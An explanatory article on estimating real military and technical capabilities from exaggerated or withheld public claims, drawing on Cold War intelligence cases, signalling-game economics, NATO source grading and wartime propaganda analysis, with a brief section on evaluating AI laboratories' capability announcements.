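# Estimating hidden military and technical capabilities from exaggerated public claims

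## What a public claim can tell about a hidden capability

Governments, armies and companies often announce what their weapons or products can do while withholding the facts needed to check those claims. Intelligence analysts have long had to estimate the real capability behind such announcements, and historians, arms-control researchers and people who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems do similar work. They treat an announcement as one piece of evidence among several, ask what the speaker gains by making it, and compare it with evidence the speaker controls less, such as photographs, serial numbers or company accounts. Their estimates are usually ranges.

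Suppose a government says it has 1,000 missiles, satellite photographs show 180, and nobody outside the country knows the true number.

The government's statement is a *claim*, which here means a public statement by an interested party about a capability or quantity. The true number is the *ground truth*, which outsiders may learn years later from captured records, or never. The *inflation factor* is the claim divided by the ground truth, so if the government claims 1,000 missiles and has 500, the factor is 2. Analysts cannot calculate the factor at the time because they don't know the ground truth, but they can put limits on it. If the 180 missiles in the photographs are all real and none has been counted twice, 180 is a *floor*, the lowest true number that the verified evidence allows. The inflation factor therefore cannot be higher than 1,000 ÷ 180, or about 5.6.

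Photographs alone give no *ceiling*, the highest value that the verified evidence allows, because more missiles may be in sheds and tunnels. If satellites detect only about one missile in five or six, a count of 180 is what we would expect from a force of 1,000, and the government's claim is true. Now suppose analysts also establish that the country has only ever had 450 engines of the right type, and that each missile needs one. The true number is then between 180 and 450, so the claim is false and the inflation factor is between 2.2 and 5.6.

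### Four questions inside one boast

A claim such as "We have 1,000 missiles" combines four separate questions: whether the weapon exists, how many there are, how well it works, and whether crews could fire it today. Evidence on one may be of very little use in answering the others. A successful test flight proves that a missile exists and gives some evidence of its performance, but it doesn't show how many the country has, because a test requires only one.

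American politicians and officers made roughly this mistake after October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Sputnik proved that Soviet engineers could build a very large rocket. Many Americans also took it as a sign that the Soviet Union would have many missiles, and by 1959 they were talking of a "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). According to Greg Thielmann's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, published by the Arms Control Association, in late 1957 the CIA expected 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960, and Air Force intelligence expected 500. The Soviet Union put its first ICBM on combat duty in January 1960 and had deployed two by the end of that year.

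According to Thielmann, part of the problem was that the agencies projected how many missiles the Soviets *could* deploy, but people debating the projections in public took them as forecasts of how many the Soviets *would* deploy. The Defense Department began to present a probable figure only in January 1960.

Counts of Iran's ballistic missiles in 2026 need the same sorting. Savage Minds' *How Flawed Are Weapons Estimates?*, a commentary and not a primary source, lists several. The Alma Research and Education Center, an Israeli research group, estimated that Iran's stock had fallen from 2,500 to around 1,000. US intelligence could confirm the destruction of only about a third of the arsenal by late March. Israeli officials warned that Iran could produce 8,000 missiles by 2027. These figures measure different things. A stock shrinks when its owner fires missiles as well as when an enemy destroys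 them, the confirmed third is the minimum destroyed, and the 8,000 is a forecast of what Iran could produce. The sources may still disagree, but comparing these figures can't show whether they do.

### Why speakers overstate

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard account of the military motive for exaggeration. States want to avoid the losses of war, but they also want a good settlement, and a state that looks stronger than it is may deter a challenge or win a concession. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev is a very clear example. After Sputnik, he bragged that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Thielmann reports that when Khrushchev's son asked him why, he answered that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

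Motives for exaggeration also vary with the audience. Napoleon's wartime bulletins kept up morale in France as well as confusing his enemies, according to Savage Minds. A government that needs allies may do better to exaggerate its weakness. Ukraine's shortages of shells and air defences are well documented, but according to the same commentary, its appeals stress urgency in ways that also put pressure on Western governments. Companies may exaggerate to attract investors and customers.

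When armed services exaggerate to win larger budgets, they often exaggerate the enemy's capabilities. The US Air Force consistently projected more Soviet ICBMs than the other services did, and it stood to gain if Congress believed the projections. Thielmann adds that governments often have foreign missile defences assessed by firms that could later win contracts to defeat them. A party can therefore have an interest in exaggerating a weapon's capability even if it does not own the weapon.

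Since everyone knows about these motives, a listener learns very little from a statement alone. If a rival state demanded less whenever a government claimed to be stronger, every government, strong or weak, would make the strongest claim it could, and the rival would learn nothing from the claims. Fearon proves a formal version of this for announcements that a speaker can make without giving anything up.

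A claim can be true even when its audience has good reason to discount it. On 18 July 1914 the German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The Russians meant it, although German leaders had good reason to discount the warning.

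### Why speakers understate

Quist's *Security Classification of Information* gives three reasons for secrecy about weapons: to keep the advantage of surprise when a new weapon is first used, to stop an adversary from preparing countermeasures, and to stop the adversary from copying the design and catching up sooner. Germany lost the first two advantages with a torpedo that steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers, because the Allies found out about it in advance and had countermeasures in place when German crews first fired it.

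Fearon points out that states may also hide strength to protect a planned first strike or to avoid looking like the aggressor. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. According to Savage Minds, this policy spares it nuclear oversight while still discouraging attack. A company that expects regulators to impose duties on its most capable products has a similar reason to understate what they can do.

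Governments make no public claims about some of their capabilities. The Allies broke German codes during the Second World War and kept it secret until 1974. Silence can also hide a weakness. American officials say little about their stock of THAAD interceptors, which shoot down ballistic missiles, and Savage Minds suggests that admitting a shortage might embolden Iran.

We might still expect a strong state to prove its strength whenever it can, and commanders sometimes do. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey, 2015) gives an example from the American Civil War. In September 1862, about 1,200 Union infantry under John Wilder held Munfordville, a Kentucky town with an important railway bridge, against a first Confederate attack. The Confederates then demanded surrender, citing a much larger army nearby, but Wilder thought this was a bluff and refused. The army, about 24,000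 strong, arrived two days later, and its commander again demanded surrender. Wilder told the Confederate general Simon Buckner that he had heard such assurances before, and that if the force was as large as they said, there was no reason he shouldn't see it. Buckner agreed. Wilder rode along the Confederate lines, counted the artillery positions and surrendered.

Buckner gave up almost nothing by allowing the inspection, and it achieved what repeated demands had not. Lindsey argues that governments don't routinely offer such inspections because an opponent who knows what he faces will also fight better. If he doesn't know, he may defend the wrong place or prepare for the wrong attack, and that can be worth more than the concessions a demonstration of strength would bring.

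Weak and strong states alike may invent capabilities or hide real ones to mislead an opponent. In 1943 the Allies had no good alternative to invading Sicily, and they knew the Germans could see this. They therefore pretended to have a large army in the eastern Mediterranean ready to attack Greece, which drew some German forces away. The following year they kept secret the mobile harbours they would use in Normandy, where there was no deep-water port. Both deceptions helped mislead the Germans about where the Allies would land. Because governments also hide real capabilities, a refusal to show missiles is only weak evidence that they don't exist.

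### Exaggeration and honest overcounting

When two pilots fire at the same aircraft and each reports shooting it down, the squadron counts one loss twice. This is a *sincere overcount*, an overstatement by people who believe it. Khrushchev's boast was *strategic exaggeration*, a deliberate overstatement meant to deter, reassure, raise money or win support. Both could inflate a figure by the same factor, but they require different remedies.

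An analyst can ask the pilots for the time and place of each enemy loss they reported and merge the duplicates. If the enemy's loss records for earlier battles turn up, the analyst can calculate how much the pilots' past totals exceeded them and reduce new totals in proportion. This should work reasonably well as long as the fighting stays similar, because the pilots' errors are not deliberate.

A ministry that exaggerates on purpose chooses how much to exaggerate. If it learns that foreigners halve its figures, it can double them. Merging duplicate reports won't help either, since there may be no individual reports behind the number. The analyst needs evidence that the ministry cannot easily arrange, such as the engine count in the invented missile case.

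Real claims often mix honest error with deliberate exaggeration. For example, pilots overcount honestly, and then a press office picks the highest total. The speaker may not know the truth either. Savage Minds cites a 2023 audit in which the US Army found that its own estimates of spare parts were frequently wrong. Motives are hard to establish even decades later. Thielmann shows that the Air Force benefited from its high missile estimates, but he says it is difficult to be definitive about why it made them. The officers who expected 500 Soviet ICBMs may have believed their own estimate.

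### Grading the source and the report separately

NATO grades each intelligence report with a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the content. The system goes back to British naval intelligence in the Second World War. The definitions below paraphrase NATO's January 2003 standard, STANAG 2511, as Dragos reproduces it.

| Letter | The source |
| --- | --- |
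| A | Completely reliable: tried and trusted |
| B | Usually reliable: right in the past, but some doubt remains in this case |
| C | Fairly reliable: of occasional use in the past, and worth some confidence |
| D | Not usually reliable: wrong more often than right |
| E | Unreliable: its record deserves no confidence |
| F | No record to judge by |

| Number | The content |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | A separate source confirms it |
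| 2 | Probably true: the sources may not be independent, but earlier reports make it likely enough |
| 3 | Possibly true: little confirmation, but it fits the target's known behaviour |
| 4 | Doubtful: it tends to conflict with known behaviour |
| 5 | Improbable: it contradicts earlier information or conflicts sharply with known behaviour |
| 6 | Nothing to compare it with |

F and 6 mean that the analyst has no basis for a grade, so they are not the lowest grades on their scales. A report from a usually reliable source is graded B2 if it is probably true and B6 if there is nothing to compare it with.

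Under the standard, analysts decide on the letter and the number independently, and the missile case shows why. Suppose the ministry has overstated its forces more often than not, which makes it a D. Its claim that the missile exists gets a 1, because the photographs confirm it. Its claim to have 1,000 of them gets a 5, because the engine count sets a ceiling of 450. The same sentence from the same source therefore yields a D1 and a D5, and an analyst who marked down both claims because of the D would have discarded a true report. The opposite error is to treat a claim as confirmed because its source is trusted. In practice, analysts tend to give matching pairs such as A1 or B2. Newspapers that repeat the ministry's figure don't improve the grade, however many there are, because they all got it from the ministry.

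The grades have limits for judging boasts. A letter describes a source's past record and leaves out what the source stands to gain from the current claim. Grades 3 to 5 depend on how well a report fits what analysts already believe, so a true report of a surprising new weapon will tend to get a poor grade.

### Announcements by AI laboratories

An AI laboratory's announcement of a new model is much like a claim about missiles, in that the company knows more about the model than its listeners do, wants investors and customers, and decides which results to publish. In its policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI describes a common form of overstatement, in which a company tests a model on something narrow, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then makes a sweeping claim about "reasoning" or "understanding". The overstatement may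 be intentional or not. The institute advises readers to ask what the company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. A tester can directly measure how often a model gets its arithmetic right but not how "intelligent" it is, so nobody could calculate an inflation factor for a claim that a model is intelligent.

Once a company releases a model, outsiders can run it on their own questions and compare the results with the announcement, whereas nobody outside an army can fire its missiles. In this way, public release is a little like Wilder's ride along the Confederate lines. But a model that stays inside the laboratory is as hard to inspect as a missile in a tunnel. Even with a public model, the company may have reached its published score with more computing power or better tools than outside testers have, so a lower score from outsiders is a reason to ask how the company ran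 its test before concluding that it exaggerated.

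## Why claims are inflated and how much to subtract

Fearon's result about free announcements applies to a speaker who always wants to look stronger and faces no penalty for lying. Economists have also worked out what happens when the speaker wants to look only a little stronger, when he is penalized for lying, and when he can offer proof. Depending on the situation, a listener should ignore the claim, subtract from it, or conclude that the speaker is stronger than he admits.

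### When talk is free

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if making it takes the speaker the same effort and brings the same penalties whether it is true or false. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In it, a speaker reports on a number that only the speaker knows, and a listener acts on the report. Both want the action to rise with the true number, but the speaker always wants it a bit higher than the listener does.

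Suppose a government tells an ally how many missiles it has, so that the ally can decide how far to rely on them. The true number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000. The ally wants an accurate estimate. The government wants the ally to overestimate by exactly 100, because relying on too many missiles that don't exist would leave both countries exposed. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the ally's estimate and the estimate that side prefers.

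Exact figures cannot be credible here. If the ally believed them, a government with 300 missiles would say 400, and the ally knows this. But the government can credibly send one of two vague messages, "fewer than 300" or "300 or more". The ally takes the middle of each range, so it estimates 150 from the first message and 650 from the second. A government with exactly 300 missiles wants the ally to believe it has 400, which is equally far from 150 and 650, so it doesn't mind which message it sends. With fewer missiles it prefers the estimate of 150, and with more it prefers 650, so it has no reason to lie about which side of 300 it is on.

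The government can convey more information when the two sides' interests are closer. If it wanted credit for only 20 extra missiles, it could credibly distinguish five ranges, with boundaries at 40, 160, 360 and 640. If it wanted credit for 250 or more extra missiles, it could convey nothing. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, restates the rule that each range is wider than the one below it by four times the speaker's bias, so claims of great strength are the vaguest. The mathematical results still hold, although Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, had to repair the original proof that such outcomes exist.

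A hostile government wants its rival to believe it has as many missiles as possible, regardless of how many it really has, so Fearon's result applies and the government's claims convey no information. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) shows that even two parties with identical interests can fail to communicate. In what economists call "babbling", the listener ignores all messages, so the speaker has no reason to choose them carefully, and the speaker chooses them at random, so the listener is right to ignore them.

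Sobel also describes research by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a speaker who cannot credibly state either of two quantities through free talk may still be able to say credibly which is larger. A ministry might exaggerate the size of both its northern and southern missile forces and yet have no reason to lie about which is larger, because ranking one too high would mean ranking the other too low. The result holds only under fairly special conditions, including that the listener starts with the same expectations about both forces.

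### When lies cost something

In practice, lying usually has drawbacks. Kartik lists penalties if an audit finds the lie, the time and money needed to falsify evidence, and people's dislike of lying. A ministry that exaggerates its missile force may have to build dummies for a parade and risks embarrassment if someone counts the real missiles.

Kartik adds such a cost to the model of Sobel and Crawford, and assumes that each further exaggeration costs more than the one before. Take a government with somewhere between 0 and 1,000 missiles that wants credit for 250 more than it has. With free talk, it could convey nothing. Now suppose that misstating its stock by some number of missiles hurts it as much as when the listener's belief misses its preferred belief by the same number. Kartik's equations then give these claims:

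| True stock | Claim | Excess | Inflation factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 263 | 163 | 2.6 |
| 300 | 519 | 219 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 737 | 237 | 1.5 |
| About 661 to 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 to 339 | 1.0 to 1.5 |

Nearly every government exaggerates, but listeners who understand the situation are not misled on average. A listener who hears a claim of 737 missiles can infer from the table that the government has 500. The government exaggerates despite the drawbacks of lying because if it honestly claimed 500, listeners would assume the usual inflation and conclude that it had only about 284.

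Because everyone knows that no government has more than 1,000 missiles, all those with more than about 661 make the same maximum claim, and the listener can only estimate the middle of that range, about 830. Kartik et al. (2007) show that if there is no upper limit, each true stock can have its own claim, so the listener can work out the stock from the claim. Claims approach the truth as the penalty for lying grows. As it falls towards zero, more and more governments make the maximum claim, until that claim gives the listener no information about their stocks.

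Some evidence supports the model. Kartik cites research showing that stock analysts give inflated recommendations when their own firm has an underwriting relationship with the company, meaning it helps sell the company's shares. He also cites laboratory experiments in which people reveal more than the cheap-talk model predicts, which is what a cost of lying would produce. Real listeners vary more than those in the model, though. Kartik et al. point to experiments in which people respond to the same message with very different degrees of sophistication, so some will take an inflated claim at face value. A foreign analyst also doesn't know the ministry's bias or its cost of lying, so he doesn't have the table.

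### When proof is cheap

Sobel sets out an argument, due to Grossman and Milgrom, that silence counts against speakers who can stay silent but cannot lie. Suppose five governments have 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 missiles, and inspectors could count any of these stocks at almost no cost. If all five stay silent, outsiders can only credit each with the average, 300. The governments with 400 and 500 gain by inviting inspectors. The remaining three average 200, so the government with 300 invites inspectors too. That lowers the average to 150, and the government with 200 follows. Only the government with 100 has no reason to invite inspectors, so outsiders can infer its stock from its silence.

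Kartik extends this reasoning to vague claims. A sceptical listener takes "at least 400 missiles" to mean 400, because a government with more would have said so, and takes silence to mean the lowest possible number.

The argument needs several conditions, and military claims often fail them. One is that speakers must be able to prove what they want the listener to believe. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can prove that she is at least as good as her performance but not that she is no better, since she might be playing badly on purpose. In the same way, a ministry that displays 500 real missiles proves that it has at least 500, which is all it needs to prove if it wants to boast. A government that wants to prove it has *no* hidden missiles has a much harder task, because showing that one shed is empty does not show that the next one is. Its failure to produce proof is therefore poor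 evidence that it is hiding something.

To draw conclusions from silence, the listener must also know that the speaker had proof to offer, and providing it must not harm the speaker in some other way. Lindsey's work on military secrecy suggests that an inspector who counts missiles may also learn where they are. Finally, all speakers must want to push the listener's estimate in the same direction. If some governments want to look strong and others want to look weak, either kind may stay silent.

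### Armed states that refuse inspection

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) shows that silence can be uninformative even if inspectors never make mistakes and cost very little. In the model, a large power must decide whether to attack a small one that may have acquired advanced weapons. Some leaders of the large power would never attack, some always would, and opportunists would attack an unarmed country but normally not an armed one. There is a small chance that the small power's leader is a dangerous type who might share his weapons with terrorists, and inspectors cannot tell whether he is.

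If the small power is unarmed, it refuses inspections because inspectors would find no weapons, which would encourage the opportunists to attack. If it is armed, it also refuses, because the large power may take a display of weapons as a sign that the leader is the dangerous type, and attack for that reason. Since the country refuses in both cases, the *likelihood ratio* of a refusal, which is its probability if the country is armed divided by its probability if the country is unarmed, is 1. A refusal should therefore leave the large power's estimate unchanged.

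The same model has another stable outcome, in which armed countries always admit inspectors, so a refusal reveals that a country is unarmed. An analyst cannot tell which outcome applies just from knowing that inspections are cheap, because the outcome also depends on what each side expects of the other. If the large power would be less inclined to attack an armed country whatever it thought of the leader, the only stable outcome is the one in which armed countries admit inspectors.

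An analyst could have gone badly wrong by assuming that Iraq's evasiveness meant the same thing in the late 1990s as it had earlier in the decade. According to Baliga and Sjöström, Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s, and he appears to have chosen to be ambiguous about them both times. When he told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons, he rejected a suggestion that the regime remove all doubt, because he thought this would encourage his enemies to attack.

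A government may have simpler reasons for ambiguity. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country with one adversary that would attack if the country looked weak and another that would strike first if the country seemed likely to become strong. Any clear statement could provoke one of them. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* finds that two states may want to keep each other guessing about their forces even though this creates a risk of war.

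### Strong states that look weak

An analyst who always subtracts assumes that the truth is smaller than the claim, and so can underestimate an opponent. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2009) describes how the American government made this error about China in late 1950, during the Korean War. China had warned the United States against advancing into North Korea. American officials looked for *costly signals*, acts that a bluffing government would find too expensive or risky, such as moving large forces across the Yalu River or preparing Beijing for air raids. They saw none and dismissed the warnings.

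In late November the US Far East Command estimated that no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" were in Korea, facing more than 440,000 United Nations troops. China had actually moved over 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. They hid during the day, and any unit that had to march in daylight had orders to stand still when aircraft appeared. The American estimate was less than a quarter of the true number, and lowering it further to allow for Chinese bluster would have increased the error.

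It is still puzzling that China hid an army that might have deterred the advance if displayed. Slantchev's explanation is that a strong state wants its opponent to think it is strong during negotiations but weak if war comes, and it cannot have both. Historians disagree about the case, and many hold that China's threats were credible but the Americans misjudged them.

In Slantchev's model, a state that may be weak or strong makes a demand. Its opponent either accepts or goes to war, and if it goes to war, it decides whether to mobilise extra forces. Suppose that mobilising would raise the opponent's chance of winning by 30 percentage points against a strong state and by 10 against a weak one, and that the opponent considers mobilising worthwhile only if it expects to gain more than 20 points. It will then mobilise only if it thinks the state is more likely to be strong than weak.

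If the opponent is initially 70% sure that the state is strong, Slantchev's equations give an outcome in which weak states always make a modest demand and strong states make the same demand about 43% of the time. Out of 100 such states, all 30 weak ones and about 30 of the 70 strong ones make the modest demand. The demand therefore lowers the probability that the state is strong from 70% to 50%. It is evidence of weakness, but an analyst who took it as proof would be wrong half the time. Strong states that pretend to be weak get worse terms if the opponent accepts the demand, but they face an unprepared enemy if it refuses.

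### A worked discount

Suppose the analyst has decided that a ministry is the ordinary kind that inflates its claims, and it claims to have 1,000 missiles. To work out how much to subtract, he needs a *prior*, meaning what he believed before he heard the claim, and a record of how much the ministry has exaggerated in the past.

Suppose the analyst's prior has a median of 200 missiles, meaning he thinks the true number is equally likely to be above or below 200. Exaggeration tends to multiply the true number, so a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows the usual bell curve, is convenient. An estimate that is double the true number is then as likely as one that is half of it. The log standard deviation measures the spread. If it is 0.7, the analyst is 95% sure that the number lies between about 51 and 789, which is 200 divided or multiplied by about 3.9.

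Suppose the ministry's past claims were inflated by a median factor of 2.5, with a log standard deviation of 0.5, so that nearly all of them were between 0.9 and 6.7 times the truth. Historians have measured inflation factors for pilots' claims in air combat, for example.

Dividing the claim by the usual exaggeration gives 1,000 ÷ 2.5 = 400. The analyst now has two estimates, 200 from the prior and 400 from the adjusted claim, and he averages their logarithms. Each estimate counts in proportion to one over the square of its log standard deviation, so the weight on the claim is:

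(1 ÷ 0.5²) ÷ (1 ÷ 0.5² + 1 ÷ 0.7²) = 4 ÷ 6.04 ≈ 0.66

The combined median is 200 × (400 ÷ 200)^0.66, or about 316 missiles. The combined log standard deviation is the square root of 1 ÷ 6.04, about 0.41, which gives a 95% range of about 143 to 703. The estimate is less than a third of the claim. This is a bigger reduction than the ministry's past exaggeration alone would suggest, because the prior lowers the estimate further.

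Now suppose the ministry still typically exaggerates by a factor of 2.5, but erratically, with a log standard deviation of 2. It has sometimes claimed a hundred times the true figure, and about a third of its claims have been understatements. The weight on the claim falls to 0.11, so the analyst learns almost nothing from it. The combined median falls to about 216, with a range of about 59 to 788.

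The consistency of an exaggeration matters much more than its size. If a ministry always multiplied its figures by exactly ten, its claims would be as useful as honest ones to anyone who knew the multiplier. Economists who studied Soviet output statistics relied on a similar point, that exaggerating output by the same factor every year does not change the growth rate.

The analyst also knows from the photographs that there are at least 180 missiles, so he can cut off the part of each distribution below 180 and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

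| What the analyst uses | Median | 95% range | Median with photographs | 95% range with photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior only | 200 | 51–789 | 301 | 185–931 |
| Prior and the consistent ministry's claim | 316 | 143–703 | 330 | 190–713 |
| Prior and the erratic ministry's claim | 216 | 59–788 | 303 | 185–902 |

Once the analyst has the photographs, the erratic ministry's claim raises the median only from 301 to 303 missiles. The consistent ministry's claim raises it to 330, but its main effect is to lower the upper end of the range from 931 to 713. So a boast of 1,000 missiles can make a very large force look less likely when the speaker's habits are well known. If the analyst also trusts the engine count that sets a ceiling of 450, the range based on the consistent ministry's claim narrows to about 188 to 438. This calculation is valid only if the prior of 200 doesn't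 already include the photographs or the engine count, because otherwise the analyst would be counting the same evidence twice.

### How the discount can fail

The ministry may find out about the discount. Suppose it has 400 missiles, used to claim 1,000, and now claims 2,000 because it knows that foreigners divide by 2.5. An analyst who keeps the old factor will raise his estimate from 316 to about 501. Kartik's model shows what could stop the claims from growing further. Its speakers and listeners already know each other's habits, and the speakers don't exaggerate more because the extra lies would hurt them more than help them. So a known discount is dangerous mainly where lying has few consequences, as it does for a ministry that doesn't have to put missiles on parade to support its figure.

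If the analyst suspects that the ministry is adjusting to him, he can increase the log standard deviation he assumes for the inflation factor. When it is 0.5, doubling the claim raises his estimate by 58%, but when it is 2, doubling the claim raises his estimate by only 8%. The larger value makes him harder to manipulate, but he also learns less from an honest claim.

A single factor may also not suit claims of every size. In the table of claims from Kartik's model, the excess over the true stock levels off at around 250 missiles, so the ratio of claim to truth shrinks as the stock grows. An analyst who applied the factor of 2.6 learnt from small claims to a claim of 737 missiles would estimate about 280, when the truth was 500. Using past claims of similar size would work better. A claim at the top of the believable range needs separate treatment, because speakers with quite different stocks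 may all make it.

More often, probably, the past factors will come from a different kind of claim. The 2.5 might come from the ministry's reports of enemy aircraft shot down, which are inflated partly by honest double counting, while its missile total is a deliberate boast. There is no good reason to expect the two to share a factor. The analyst can allow for this by adding a second source of error. He has to guess its size, but leaving it out would assume that it is zero. If he thinks the typical factor for missiles could differ from 2.5 with a log standard deviation of 1, the total spread is the square root of 0.5² + 1², about 1.12. The median estimate then falls from 316 to about 243, and the range widens to about 76 to 778.

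No factor properly accounts for a state that is feigning weakness. With the original numbers, the calculation gives only about a 0.2% probability that the ministry has more missiles than it claims, and an analyst using such a calculation on China in 1950 would have been confidently wrong. An analyst who thinks the state might gain from surprise should add a separate hypothesis, with its own probability, that it is understating its strength.

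The calculation also treats the prior and the claim as independent, although a ministry that knows roughly what foreigners believe can tailor its claim to those beliefs. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, finds that a speaker's messages can become less informative when listeners have evidence of their own. If this applies to ministries, their statements may become less useful than their past record suggests when an analyst gets better photographs.

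## Analysis of propaganda, press reports and silence

An analyst who can't trust the number in a claim can still study how the speaker words it, whom he addresses and when he speaks. A minister who lies about how many missiles he has usually chooses his lies with some knowledge of the truth, so an analyst can sometimes infer part of the truth from those choices. During the Second World War, the American and British governments both employed people to draw such inferences from German propaganda.

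### Working backwards from the wording

The American analysts belonged to the Foreign Broadcast Intelligence Service of the Federal Communications Commission. After the war Alexander George, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, compared their inferences with captured German documents and published the results in 1959 as *Propaganda Analysis*. The book contains 20 case studies, according to the CIA's review, *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*. One is about whether Germany would launch an offensive against Russia in 1943, and another is about German expectations in 1942 of an Allied second front.

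The analysts typically began with a small detail, such as a slight change in what German media told the same audience, or a difference between what the media told Germans and foreigners. They then tried to work out what could have caused it.

Suppose German radio has said for weeks that a besieged city will fall within days, and then starts to praise the patience of the besieging troops. The analyst first asks what the propagandist wants, which is probably for listeners to stop expecting a quick victory. He then asks what German leaders must believe to want this. Perhaps they have learnt that the siege will take months. Next he looks for other explanations that fit the broadcasts equally well. The leaders might expect the city to fall on Friday and want the victory to come as a pleasant surprise, or an editor might have tired of the old line. The analyst compares these explanations with what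 he knows about the siege and with broadcasts in other languages, and prefers the one that best explains the new wording.

George calls this the indirect method, because the analyst first infers the propagandist's aims and then, from those, the leaders' beliefs. The direct method relies on a regularity, such as a phrase that has tended to appear before offensives, which the analyst doesn't need to explain. It requires a long record of similar cases. The indirect method can work in a new situation, but it fails if the analyst misjudges what the propagandist wants or if the generals haven't told the propagandist what they know.

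The FCC analysts often relied on whether a telling phrase appeared at all, and did little counting. George faults them for not counting where counts would have helped. The CIA reviewer thought analysts should ask, for each problem, how best to combine counting with close reading.

According to the review, most of the inferences that George could score were accurate. This is a better record than we might expect from a method that relies so heavily on judgement, but it is an imperfect measure of accuracy. George could score an inference only if the German records settled the matter, and the unscored inferences may have been less accurate. Also, an analyst who predicts that German leaders are worried about a battle they are losing will usually be right without listening to the radio. To know how much the propaganda added, we would need to compare the FCC analysts with people who had the same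 newspapers and maps but no broadcasts.

Before the Allies landed in North Africa in November 1942, the FCC analysts missed signs in German propaganda that the country's leaders were worried about the region. Nobody had told them to look for such signs, so they kept searching for German views about a landing across the English Channel or in northern Europe. British analysts, who knew what to look for, did better. The wording of propaganda was apparently easier to interpret for analysts who already had a good list of possible explanations.

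An enemy who plans a surprise may decide not to prepare his public for it, in which case his propaganda will contain no sign of it. An earlier paper, *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (George, 1955), studied how to detect an opponent's initiatives from propaganda. In the book, George argues that propaganda analysis may be more useful after a major action has begun, when policymakers want to know what the enemy hopes to achieve by it. He concludes cautiously that analysts can diagnose some things from propaganda and could improve their techniques.

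### The promised retaliation

British analysts made the most famous inference in George's book. In 1943, as Allied bombers destroyed German cities, German propagandists promised the public that Germany would retaliate with new weapons. These were the V-1, a small pilotless aircraft carrying a bomb, and the V-2, a long-range rocket. The British wanted to know whether Germany really had such weapons and, if so, when it would attack.

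The analysts assumed that German propagandists would not deliberately mislead the German people about an increase in German power. Inventing a victory weapon would raise morale for a few weeks, but people would then ask where it was, and the propagandists needed them to believe later broadcasts. The analysts therefore concluded that Germany had some sort of new weapon. They used subtle shifts in the propaganda to judge what German leaders privately thought of it.

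The analysts used a similar argument to estimate the date. They reasoned that Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, would avoid promising retaliation too long before Germany could deliver it. According to the CIA review, the British assumed he would allow himself three months at most. If he began making firm promises on 1 November, for example, he probably expected the attack by about 1 February. A vaguer promise would suggest a later or less certain date.

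The terms of the promise did change. TIME's *One Fell Stroke*, a wartime report, quotes a German prediction that the retaliation would be powerful enough "to influence the development of the war". It also notes that the Germans could no longer promise to repay the Allies bomb for bomb. Berlin now said it would be "superfluous to retaliate for ruins with ruins" and that retaliation would take a surprising form, "spiritually as well as politically". A speaker who talks this way might have a revolutionary weapon or might be preparing listeners not to expect one. To tell which, an analyst would have to see how the wording changed next.

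Ordinary British readers were more sceptical than the analysts. TIME's *The Enemy* reports that two British newspapers dismissed Goebbels's threat of a "terrible reply" to the air raids as propaganda. TIME also cites a British opinion poll in which 59% of people thought the Germans were bluffing about their secret weapon.

The first V-1s fell on London in mid-June 1944, so the analysts were right that the weapon existed and the majority in the poll was wrong. But the three-month rule estimates only when the propagandist expects the weapon, and German engineering problems or Allied bombing could prove him wrong. If three months pass without an attack, the rule doesn't help the analyst decide whether the promise was a bluff or the weapon is late.

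A British scientific intelligence report from June 1943, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images, shows that the Allies already knew of German work on long-range rockets. This knowledge made the propaganda more useful. Reports from Germany could show that engineers were testing rockets, and the propaganda's promises gave some idea of whether German leaders expected the rockets to work.

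Events after June 1944 support the idea that promises at home have drawbacks. The editor's introduction to Goebbels's *The Question of Revenge* (1944), his first article on the use of the V-1, says that after months of promises Germans had been longing for a sign of the new weapons, and that Goebbels realised they might come to expect too much. The introduction to *First Results of the V-1*, also from Das Reich, says that the weapons gave Germans hope but also made them overconfident, which was a problem for Goebbels.

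In the terms of Kartik's model, lying hurts a propagandist who addresses his own public, so the analyst can learn something from what he says. Lying hurts him less when he addresses foreigners, as Khrushchev largely did with his missile boasts, because foreigners, unlike his own public, can't punish him by ceasing to obey. It also hurts him less if he is vague about dates. In 1939, after the fall of Poland, Hitler called on Britain to make peace and boasted that the moment "might very quickly come" to use a weapon with which nobody could attack Germany. CIA's *Review The Mare's Nest*, a review of a book on the V-weapons, quotes the speech. An analyst applying the three-month rule to it would have expected a new weapon by early 1940, more than four years before the V-1.

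The premise probably also weakens as defeat approaches. A government that expects to lose the war within weeks has little reason to care whether people will believe it next year, so it may promise weapons it doesn't have.

### An estimate the Israelis didn't believe

In May 1967 the CIA had to assess a document in which a friendly government exaggerated its enemies' strength. Egypt had moved troops into the Sinai Peninsula and announced that it would close the Gulf of Aqaba, Israel's only outlet to the Red Sea. On 23 May the CIA told President Lyndon Johnson in a paper that Israel could defend itself against Arab attacks on all fronts at once, or hold three fronts while attacking successfully on the fourth.

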